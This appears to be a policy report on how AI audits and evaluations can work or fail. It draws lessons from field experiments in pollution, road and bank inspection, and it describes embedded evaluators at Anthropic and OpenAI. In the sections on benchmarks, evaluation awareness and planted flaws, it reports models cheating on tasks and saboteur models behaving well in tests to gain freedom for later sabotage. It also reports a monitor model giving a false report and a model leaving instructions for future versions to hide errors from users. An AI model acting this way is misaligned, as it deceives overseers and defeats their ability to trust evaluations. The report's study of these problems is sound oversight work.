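If experts are scarce, a regulator might instead give AI tools to people with little experience. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tried this with 71 university students, most of whom had never attacked an AI system. The students looked for failures in a shopping assistant, such as dangerous recommendations or invented product specifications.

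Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half began with help, so practice should not favour either condition. The AI system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, suggested attacks, flagged possible failures in the assistant's responses and drafted a report. The student chose which attacks to send and made the final decision on the findings.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
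|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure covered per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Responses rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The effect on success was large, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean that everyone whose result changed did better with help. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse. The other 35, about half the group, had no success with or without help.

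The help broadened what each student tried more than what the group tried. Together, the 71 students covered every attack strategy and every type of failure on the researchers' lists, both with and without help. Some strategies that only two or three students had tried without help became more common with it. That breadth is useful to an auditor with one or two people on a case, but a large group may have it without help. Six students also said that the suggestions had drawn them towards attacks of the same form.

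The assessments are harder to trust. The software flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 responses, and for these the students chose the same failure type as the software 96% of the time and the same severity rating 81% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Agreement alone doesn't show that the students were wrong, because the software could have been right. But they rated 133 responses high or critical while counting only 51 attacks as successful, which suggests that many of the severity ratings came from the software rather than the students' own judgment.

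This also weakens the main result, because the students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and when they had AI help, they did so alongside software that flagged nearly nine responses in ten. The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% may reflect both better attacks and more generous marking. Park and colleagues suggest that experts could judge all the conversations again without knowing which condition each came from. With 558 attacks, that would be a modest job, and an auditor using such tools could do the same with a random sample of its own cases.

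A regulator could keep most of the benefit by letting the software suggest attacks but hiding its verdict until the auditor has recorded their own. The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed also wanted to replay a successful attack after the developer had fixed the fault, to see whether the fix worked. A person would then have to discover each failure only once, and software could test for it from then on. One of the practitioners already described the work as managing "the red teaming agents" instead of carrying out attacks.

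### What checking did to benchmark scores

An automated evaluation can also be wrong because the test is faulty, and people can find such faults by examining the questions, without studying any model in depth. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the software-engineering benchmark. The audit covered 138 problems that leading models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. OpenAI later judged about 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to be broken.

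Mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors, even though mathematics has clearer right answers than software. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked at problems that models failed, so it was in effect a lower-tailed audit of the test questions. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it can't find tests that accept bad work, because those show up as passes. An auditor mainly worried about a dangerous model passing should spend at least part of its time checking passes.

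METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate was higher when those runs counted as successes rather than failures.

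The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its work were the same. Running the tests again would not narrow the range, because the disagreement is about what should count as success. A cheating run is a failure, or perhaps no evidence at all, if the evaluation is meant to measure what the model can do by honest means, but it is the relevant finding if the aim is to learn whether the model can be trusted with a task. An expert has to decide what the evaluation should measure and read enough successful runs to know how often the model cheats. A few hours of this work can change the result more than thousands of additional runs. METR also regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher estimates should carry little weight.

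### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness produces a different error, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, even if the question and the scoring are sound. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, an evaluation will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. With 100,000 runs, the margin of error is only about 0.03 percentage points, so the figure is precise but ten times too low. If the next model recognises 99% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.02% and the model appears ten times safer, even though it still misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real.

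Researchers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. For example, when one of the saboteurs in the study by Treutlein and colleagues received an unauthorised request, it questioned in its reasoning whether the situation was real, and noted that good behaviour in a test might win it more freedom for sabotage later. Such remarks are useful evidence, but counting them doesn't measure the whole problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it, or voice a suspicion and then behave as it would have anyway.

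Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to notice tests and behave well in them, and they list this as a limit of their result. Bowman's perfect score is therefore weak evidence about a model that can reliably tell an audit from ordinary work. Reading such a model's test conversations more skillfully wouldn't help, since they would contain nothing incriminating. Experts would do better to compare the test results with records of the model's real use, and to treat a large difference as a reason to distrust the tests.

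### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw is one that somebody deliberately designed and trained into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal workings. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. But Taylor and colleagues note that a team that trains a model specifically to fool auditors may produce something harder to detect than an accidental flaw. Success rates from these games could therefore overstate or understate how well auditors find accidental flaws, so an auditor can't correct them simply by adjusting them downward.

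The games also contain a much higher share of saboteurs than an auditor is likely to meet in practice. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly accuses 10% of innocent models. In a game with three saboteurs and two innocent models, about 93% of its accusations will be right. If only one real model in a hundred is a saboteur, about 8% will be right. Each accusation requires a long expert investigation, so experts would spend about eleven of every twelve investigations on innocent models. Bowman made no false accusations, but the game had only two innocent models, so his false-alarm rate could still be high.

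Flaws that nobody planted even interfere with the scoring of the games. The models in *AuditBench* had some peculiarities before anyone planted anything, and an agent that reported one of these instead of the planted behaviour would be marked as having failed. Treutlein and colleagues saw something similar when one of their supposedly innocent models, acting as a monitor of other AI systems, gave a clearly false and misleading report, which nobody had trained it to do.

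Auditing agents have found behaviours that researchers did not plant. Anthropic used its agents on Claude Opus 4 before release, and they found several notable behaviours that appear in its published assessment of the model. This is better evidence of the agents' practical value than finding planted flaws. But there is no complete list of Claude Opus 4's flaws, so nobody knows what share the agents found.

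A back-check can give a rough idea of that share. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model, a second team working independently finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about 5 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same places, as two copies of one auditing agent almost certainly would. A human team working from the company's records would make a better second check.

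## Field experiments and agency records from other inspected industries

Auditing games measure whether an auditor can find a flaw, but a regulator also needs to know whether companies take more care when they expect an audit. AI auditing is too new to provide much evidence on this. In pollution control, road building and banking, researchers have compared parties that faced more inspection with parties that faced less, sometimes where a lottery had decided who faced more. Several of these studies measured the results without relying on the inspectors' reports.

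### Auditors whom the factory hires

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures emissions and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards are strict on paper. A team may audit at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm must give up a client after three years, and a firm that files false reports can lose its licence.

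*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system produced mostly false reports. For the study, independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particulate matter from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the engineers', were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

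Audit prices also suggested that auditors were skipping the work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
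- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of all pollution readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the false reports came more from the terms of the job than from a few dishonest firms. If a regulator only removed dishonest auditors, their replacements would have the same reasons to lie.

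Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories responded most because accurate reports exposed them to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where emissions exceeded ten times the limit.

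The size of the pollution effect is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few control factories had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution in that group jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, and didn't jump in the control group. This hints that the pay had an effect of its own, but the timing wasn't randomised. The changes probably also depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without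 doing more accurate work. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adopting all four changes together, but weak evidence for adopting only some of them, such as paying AI evaluators from a central fund while letting developers choose them.

Back-checks take expert time, but perhaps less than they seem to. If an auditor repeated a fifth of its audits in full, back-checks would take one in every six expert hours. In Gujarat, the engineers repeated only the pollution measurements. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the whole reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, though the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution.

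About three factories in ten submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform didn't change that. Pollution fell less among the factories that did submit audits, which Duflo and colleagues take as a sign that especially dirty factories had been staying away under the ordinary system. A voluntary audit scheme for AI developers would also let developers stay away, including the worst ones, and better auditors wouldn't prevent this.

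### Extra inspections sent out by lottery

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment the same researchers ran in Gujarat alongside the audit reform, using the regulator's own inspectors. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories and had to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

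The number of inspections was a poor measure of the programme's success. According to the working paper *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2014), inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit factories in the treated group as those in the control group, and more than twice as likely to cite them for violations. But they were no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. The average inspection in the treated group also imposed about half as much cost on the factory as one in the control group.

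The reason seems to be which factories got the extra inspections. When the regulator chose where to go, it spread its visits very unevenly. Half the factories got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Random assignment sent most of the extra visits to factories that the regulator had passed over, often for good reason. Inspectors then found moderate violations, for which the regulator rarely imposes a costly penalty. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator and the factories. In its simulations, the inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

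They also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, but even poor information can make targeted inspections more effective than random ones. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 factories are extreme polluters, and the regulator lists 20 suspects, including 6 of the 10. The list is wrong about 14 factories and misses 4 extreme polluters. Inspecting the 20 listed factories would still find 6 extreme polluters, three times the average of 2 that 20 random inspections would find.

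This is a reason for an AI regulator not to judge a programme by the number of audits completed or minor faults recorded. But it doesn't prove that random audits are always weak. The extra inspections did find violations, and they might have achieved more if the regulator had punished moderate violations more heavily.

### Telling villages that auditors will come

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied the threat of an audit more directly. The Indonesian government was paying for small road projects, averaging about $8,900 each, and a government agency normally audited about 4% of them. Olken randomly selected 283 of 608 villages and arranged for officials there to be told, before construction began, that their project was certain to be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

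To measure theft, Olken estimated what each road had really cost. Engineers dug ten holes in every road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material always blows away or sinks, so he also built four short test roads with known quantities and measured how much the engineers could find afterwards. He counted spending as missing if a village reported it but the engineers couldn't account for it.

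Missing spending on the roads was 27.7% in villages without the promised audits and 19.2% in villages with them. This reduction of about eight percentage points is worth roughly $700 on an average project. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that this more than covered the cost of the audits. However, with one set of controls, the estimated reduction for the roads alone shrinks to 4.8 points and could be due to chance, although the estimate that includes smaller works, such as culverts and retaining walls, stays at about nine points.

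The threat of an audit seems to have produced the effect. Villages that had already been audited once during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit, and Olken's engineers finished measuring before the final audits. This supports the case for promising audits in advance.

But nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported some problem in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, and few would have proved theft in court. Villages whose administration the auditors scored higher did have less money missing, so the auditors weren't wholly corrupt and could tell that something was wrong even when they couldn't prove it. Missing spending fell much further, to about 6%, in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. An auditor of AI developers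 could be in a similar position if its report lists poor record-keeping and no one has to act on it.

The auditors didn't check whom a village hired, and more of the project jobs went to relatives of project officials in audited villages. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption replaced another, though officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Either way, it is a field example of the multitask problem.

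Olken also tried a cheaper substitute for experts. In some villages he handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly fell. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. The comment forms helped only where schools distributed them without the village government's involvement.

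The experiment compares a 4% chance of an audit with certainty, so a regulator can't infer from it what a 50% chance would achieve. Half the audits would bring half the benefit if the effect grew in proportion to the chance of an audit, but might bring nearly all of it or none if officials respond to a threshold, as in the inspection game.

### How the Federal Reserve divides supervisors' hours

The decision that most resembles an AI auditor's is how to divide a fixed staff among organisations of very different size and risk. None of these experiments covers it, but *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) does, using the Federal Reserve's internal records of supervisors' hours. The records run from 1998 to 2014 and cover about 770 American bank holding companies, each with at least $1 billion in assets. The average company received about 1,500 hours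 a year, a little less than one full-time supervisor would work. Large companies received about three times the average, and smaller ones about a fifth of it.

A simple comparison of hours and outcomes would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that already worry them. More supervision could then appear to cause trouble. Eisenbach and colleagues looked for differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own risk, and found three sources:

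- Each of the Fed's twelve districts has its own staff, so a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need attention.
- The largest banks in a district get more attention than banks of the same size that aren't the largest in theirs.
- Some smaller, healthy banks need an examination only every second year, on a schedule that earlier examinations determined.

Using these differences, they estimate that doubling a bank's hours lowers its chance of severe stress (failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings) in the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks that already have those ratings, the reduction is 8 percentage points. Doubling the hours at such a bank takes more additional hours, since these banks already receive over three times as many as the safest ones. Even so, the model implies that supervisors would need to shift more hours to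 risky banks to minimise the number of banks in distress. Their apparent preference for safer banks weakens their response to risk by about 30%. This is the closest these records come to supporting audits after bad results, although the finding concerns preventing harm, not designing incentives.

A bank ten times as big as another needs only about four times as many supervisory hours for the same effect on its risk. Supervisors give it about ten times as many, because they care much more about a large bank failing.

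After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Fed increased its supervisory staff by about half and roughly halved the share of hours spent on smaller banks, which implies that total hours at those banks fell by about a quarter. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shift increased risk at small banks more than it reduced risk at large ones, raising average risk across all banks. The shift could still have been the right choice, because the average gives a small local bank the same weight as one whose failure would spread through the financial system. The researchers don't claim to know which allocation is best for society.

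Eisenbach (2016) reported, in an earlier summary of this research, that when distressed banks need more supervision, supervisors take the hours from small banks and not from large ones. An AI regulator could easily do the same after an incident at a leading developer, dropping its audits of smaller companies when nobody else is watching them.

If the Fed had entered the crisis with its 2014 staff, bank distress would have been about 10% lower over the period, according to the model. Moving supervisors' hours between districts would also have reduced average distress, because some districts had much greater staff shortages than others. National AI institutes that each audit only the developers in their own country could end up with the same uneven shortages.

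These estimates depend on the model and on the assumption that the three sources of variation affect banks only through supervision. The outcome measure is partly the supervisors' own rating, so extra hours might uncover a hidden problem, worsen the rating, and make supervision look less useful than it is. Eisenbach and colleagues got similar results when they used very low profits and outright failures as the outcomes instead.

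Kandrac and Schlusche (2019) studied lenders whose supervisors unexpectedly quit when the local supervisory office moved elsewhere. The lenders then took more risk. Because the supervisors left over the move and not over anything the lenders had done, this increase is better evidence of what supervision had been preventing. However, the study shows what happens when supervision collapses, and a regulator usually has to decide on smaller changes.

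### Judgement, algorithm or lottery

In Gujarat, inspectors chose targets much better than a lottery did. An algorithm might do better than both, and American workplace inspections provide some evidence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme for workplaces with high injury rates that allocated some of its inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared workplaces that did and didn't get an inspection. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over the next five years. The paper then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that better targeting could have prevented up to about twice as many.

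The average of 2.4 is based on random assignment. The doubling is a calculation about a policy that OSHA didn't carry out, and it assumes that employers would have behaved the same way under that policy. A company that knew which factors the algorithm used might change its reports but not its workplace.

An algorithm for choosing audits can predict where harm is likely or where an audit would reduce it, and the two predictions can lead to very different choices. The numbers below are invented.

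| Type of workplace | Number | Injuries a year at each | Share that an inspection prevents | Injuries prevented per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, hard to improve | 20 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Fairly dangerous, easy to improve | 30 | 6 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Safe | 50 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |

In one example, 20 inspections would prevent 10 injuries at the most dangerous workplaces, 30 at workplaces that are easy to improve, and about 13 at workplaces chosen by lottery. The lottery would prevent more injuries than targeting the most dangerous workplaces, even with an algorithm that predicts risk correctly. An AI auditor could make the same mistake of targeting risk alone by repeatedly sending its experts to a developer that has terrible test results and no intention of changing. But if the auditor can block a release, finding a dangerous model is worthwhile even if its developer is unwilling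 to change.

A regulator can't fill in the fourth column from ordinary inspection records, because it has to know what would have happened at the same kind of workplace without an inspection. Inspectors who always visit the workplaces that worry them leave no similar ones uninspected for comparison. OSHA chose workplaces to inspect by lottery, so similar ones that weren't drawn could serve as the comparison.

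Inspection records also leave out violations at sites the inspectors didn't visit. In the example of the 20 suspected factories, a regulator that inspected only those would find that 30% were extreme polluters. It couldn't tell whether its list was good, because the other 80 might include no extreme polluters or just as high a share. An algorithm trained on these records would learn to repeat the inspectors' choices.

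Suppose the regulator inspects a random 20 of the other 80 and finds one extreme polluter. If the list were no better than chance, the regulator would find one or no extreme polluters less than 1% of the time, so it can be fairly sure that its list is useful. But the 80 could still contain from 1 to about 17 extreme polluters. A small random sample can therefore show whether targeting works at all, but it is much too small to estimate how many extreme polluters the list misses.

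Gaining this knowledge modestly reduces the total effect of inspections. If a chosen inspection does three times as much good as a random one, as in the Gujarat simulations, a regulator that assigns a fifth of its inspections at random loses about 13% of the total effect. If its list for choosing inspections is poor, it can make up that loss by improving the list.

Measuring the effect of targeted audits requires another lottery, this time among the suspects, which would leave some of them unaudited. No sensible regulator would do that when the suspected problem could lead to a catastrophe. It could instead audit all of them in random order. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group for a few months, provided they didn't know how long they had to wait.

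### From factories to AI developers

The biggest obstacle to copying these experiments is that only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The 2013 Gujarat study estimated the effect on pollution using readings from about 200 factories, and that effect, 0.21 standard deviations, was only just distinguishable from chance. With ten developers, the margin of error would be more than four times as wide, so a comparable trial could detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

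A regulator could get a larger sample by randomly selecting what experts audit inside each company, such as internal tools, customer deployments, model updates or weeks of logs, and comparing the audited items with the rest. However, an audit can also affect people who aren't audited. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because officials in a village without an audit would worry if auditors were visiting a neighboring village. Teams in the same company would certainly hear about each other's audits and might all become more careful. The extra care would be welcome, but the comparison would then understate the effect of auditing.

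Back-checks are also less effective when an auditor has few clients. In Gujarat, if each of a team's 15 clients has a 20% chance of a back-check, the team has a 96% chance of at least one in a year. At the same rate, an AI auditor with two clients would have only a 36% chance. To match the Gujarat team's risk, someone would have to back-check about four in five of the AI auditor's audits, which may be feasible because leading developers are audited so rarely.

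Factories change slowly enough that an engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable reading. An AI company may have replaced the model, its instructions or its filters by then. But the company can save an exact copy of the model and rerun a test on it, whereas no one can remeasure a factory's past emissions. A regulator that wants useful back-checks should therefore require developers to keep the audited version, its settings and its logs. Interviews and security inspections can't be rerun on a saved copy, so a second team should repeat them soon after the first.

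Fast change also weakens inspectors' judgement. The Gujarat regulator could use years of visits to guess which factories were dirty. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and the experience of the people choosing whom to audit will be partly out of date. An AI regulator shouldn't assume that its choices are three times as good as random selection until someone has checked.

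It is hard to tell whether inspections work when the harms they are meant to prevent are rare. Only 0.5% of the banks in the Federal Reserve records failed in an average year. At that rate, a regulator watching five AI developers would expect one failure in 40 years. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore also studied bad ratings and low profits, which are much more common. The equivalents for AI might be near misses, safeguards that fail in use or unauthorised actions by AI agents. But nobody can yet show that a company with fewer small AI incidents is less likely to cause a catastrophe, whereas banks have failed often enough for researchers to check that bad ratings are a warning sign of failure. A developer might also record fewer incidents because it looks for them less.

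AI also has no agreed unit of safety and no settled standard for how much care is enough. The Gujarat engineers, by contrast, could compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and Olken could check a road by digging it up. If two auditors disagree about an AI developer's safeguards, a back-check can show that they disagree but not who is right. Paying auditors for matching the back-checks rewarded accuracy in Gujarat, but in AI it could reward them for guessing what their colleagues will say.

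Models with planted flaws are the closest substitute for Olken's test roads. A regulator could slip a few into an auditor's caseload and use the results to judge the auditor, as long as the auditor couldn't tell which models they were. For company records and interviews, the regulator would need to settle on narrower facts that two teams can check independently, such as whether a required test took place before release or who approved an exception.

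The political setting was also favourable. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief by 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, records that the Gujarat regulator approved the changes and joined the study team from the start. The regulator already had the power to close factories and a history of using it. An AI auditor that adopts random assignment and back-checks without the backing of such a regulator might get more accurate reports and still see no change in what developers do.

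## Audits of AI developers in practice: staff, access and triggers

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose the auditors who now work inside the companies, rather than having a lottery or a regulator assign them. The companies and the auditors negotiated what the auditors could see, whom they could question and what they could publish. Those terms probably affect how useful an hour of expert time is more than the choice between auditing good results and bad ones.

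### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that the team has six people. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

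METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a system that Anthropic is still developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

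SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives first-tier evaluators a reason not to offend the company that decides whether to promote them. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

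Anthropic says it runs the programme because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. The public then has to trust the evaluators, so the right to redact is the most important term in the agreement. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

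Redactions can remove much of the important evidence from a published report. In November, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

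METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

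Software can calculate the growth of an index, but the choice between 1.4 and 1.9 depends on why Anthropic's scores differ from other developers', and the 80% figure depends on how Anthropic's researchers work. METR's staff used internal data and about fifteen interviews to judge both. Outsiders can't properly check those judgments without the redacted evidence.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, but a company with something to hide could make it about the same evidence, so it helps that METR saw the material and could describe what was missing. McCandlish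 adds that this study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so its redactions aren't a test of the October terms.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A year earlier, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had presented outside assessment mainly as a way to confirm or add to the company's claims about its models' capabilities and safeguards. The new agreements also cover training and internal use, where problems can arise before there is a product to test.

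Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has the most detailed public terms. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
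4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that for this work Apollo will get training data, records of rewards and reasoning, and the ability to question intermediate versions of a model. An outside test of a finished model lacks these kinds of evidence. For instance, OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, and a model that does this could still pass a test before release.

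The other three assessors have different tasks. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it learns.

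Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Engineering help can be useful without being an independent audit, so an overseer counting the expert hours spent auditing OpenAI should probably leave out most of Goodfire's.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says the scopes are very narrow, only two of the four groups really seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.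 If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee with a complaint about a manager might never come forward if the company has to hear about the conversation first. The approval rule could therefore prevent Apollo from getting the most useful interviews.

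Apollo can publish what it hears in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that the team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can report the gap if the logs show it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

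### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that employee-level access brings as many documents as an employee receives. He expects a team that also has to design its own tests to spend most of its time keeping up and to leave some material unread. He says he has seen two-person audits of large systems find real faults in the areas they reached but provide no real assurance about the rest.

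The table compares the size of some recent audits. It assumes that everyone works 40 hours a week on the audit, which may be too high for some people.

| Audit | Staff and time | Approximate expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents | 1 person, 3 weeks | 120 |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 people, 3 weeks | 240 |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | 1,100 |
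| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | 4,200 |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | 6 people | 240 a week |

According to METR, the two smallest audits both found new vulnerabilities, so a few people with deep access to one system can find them. A fault they have demonstrated is real regardless of the team's size. Krell's objection is stronger against a clean report. If six people find no serious problem at a company, that result depends on how they chose what to read and how much they left unread, and a short public summary may not include either.

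Anthropic compares its programme with banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined procedures. On hours alone, he may be too harsh. In the Federal Reserve records that Eisenbach and colleagues studied, large banks received an average of about 4,500 supervisory hours a year, and six full-time evaluators would provide about twice that. But a leading AI developer is more like the very largest banks, which received more than the average. Bank examiners also know what a sound loan file looks like, while METR's staff have to work out what to look for as they go.

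Krell's test is whether the number of embedded staff grows as models become more capable. That is a reasonable demand, but increasing the staff from six to twelve would help less than expected if all twelve were limited to the same short list of approved interviews.

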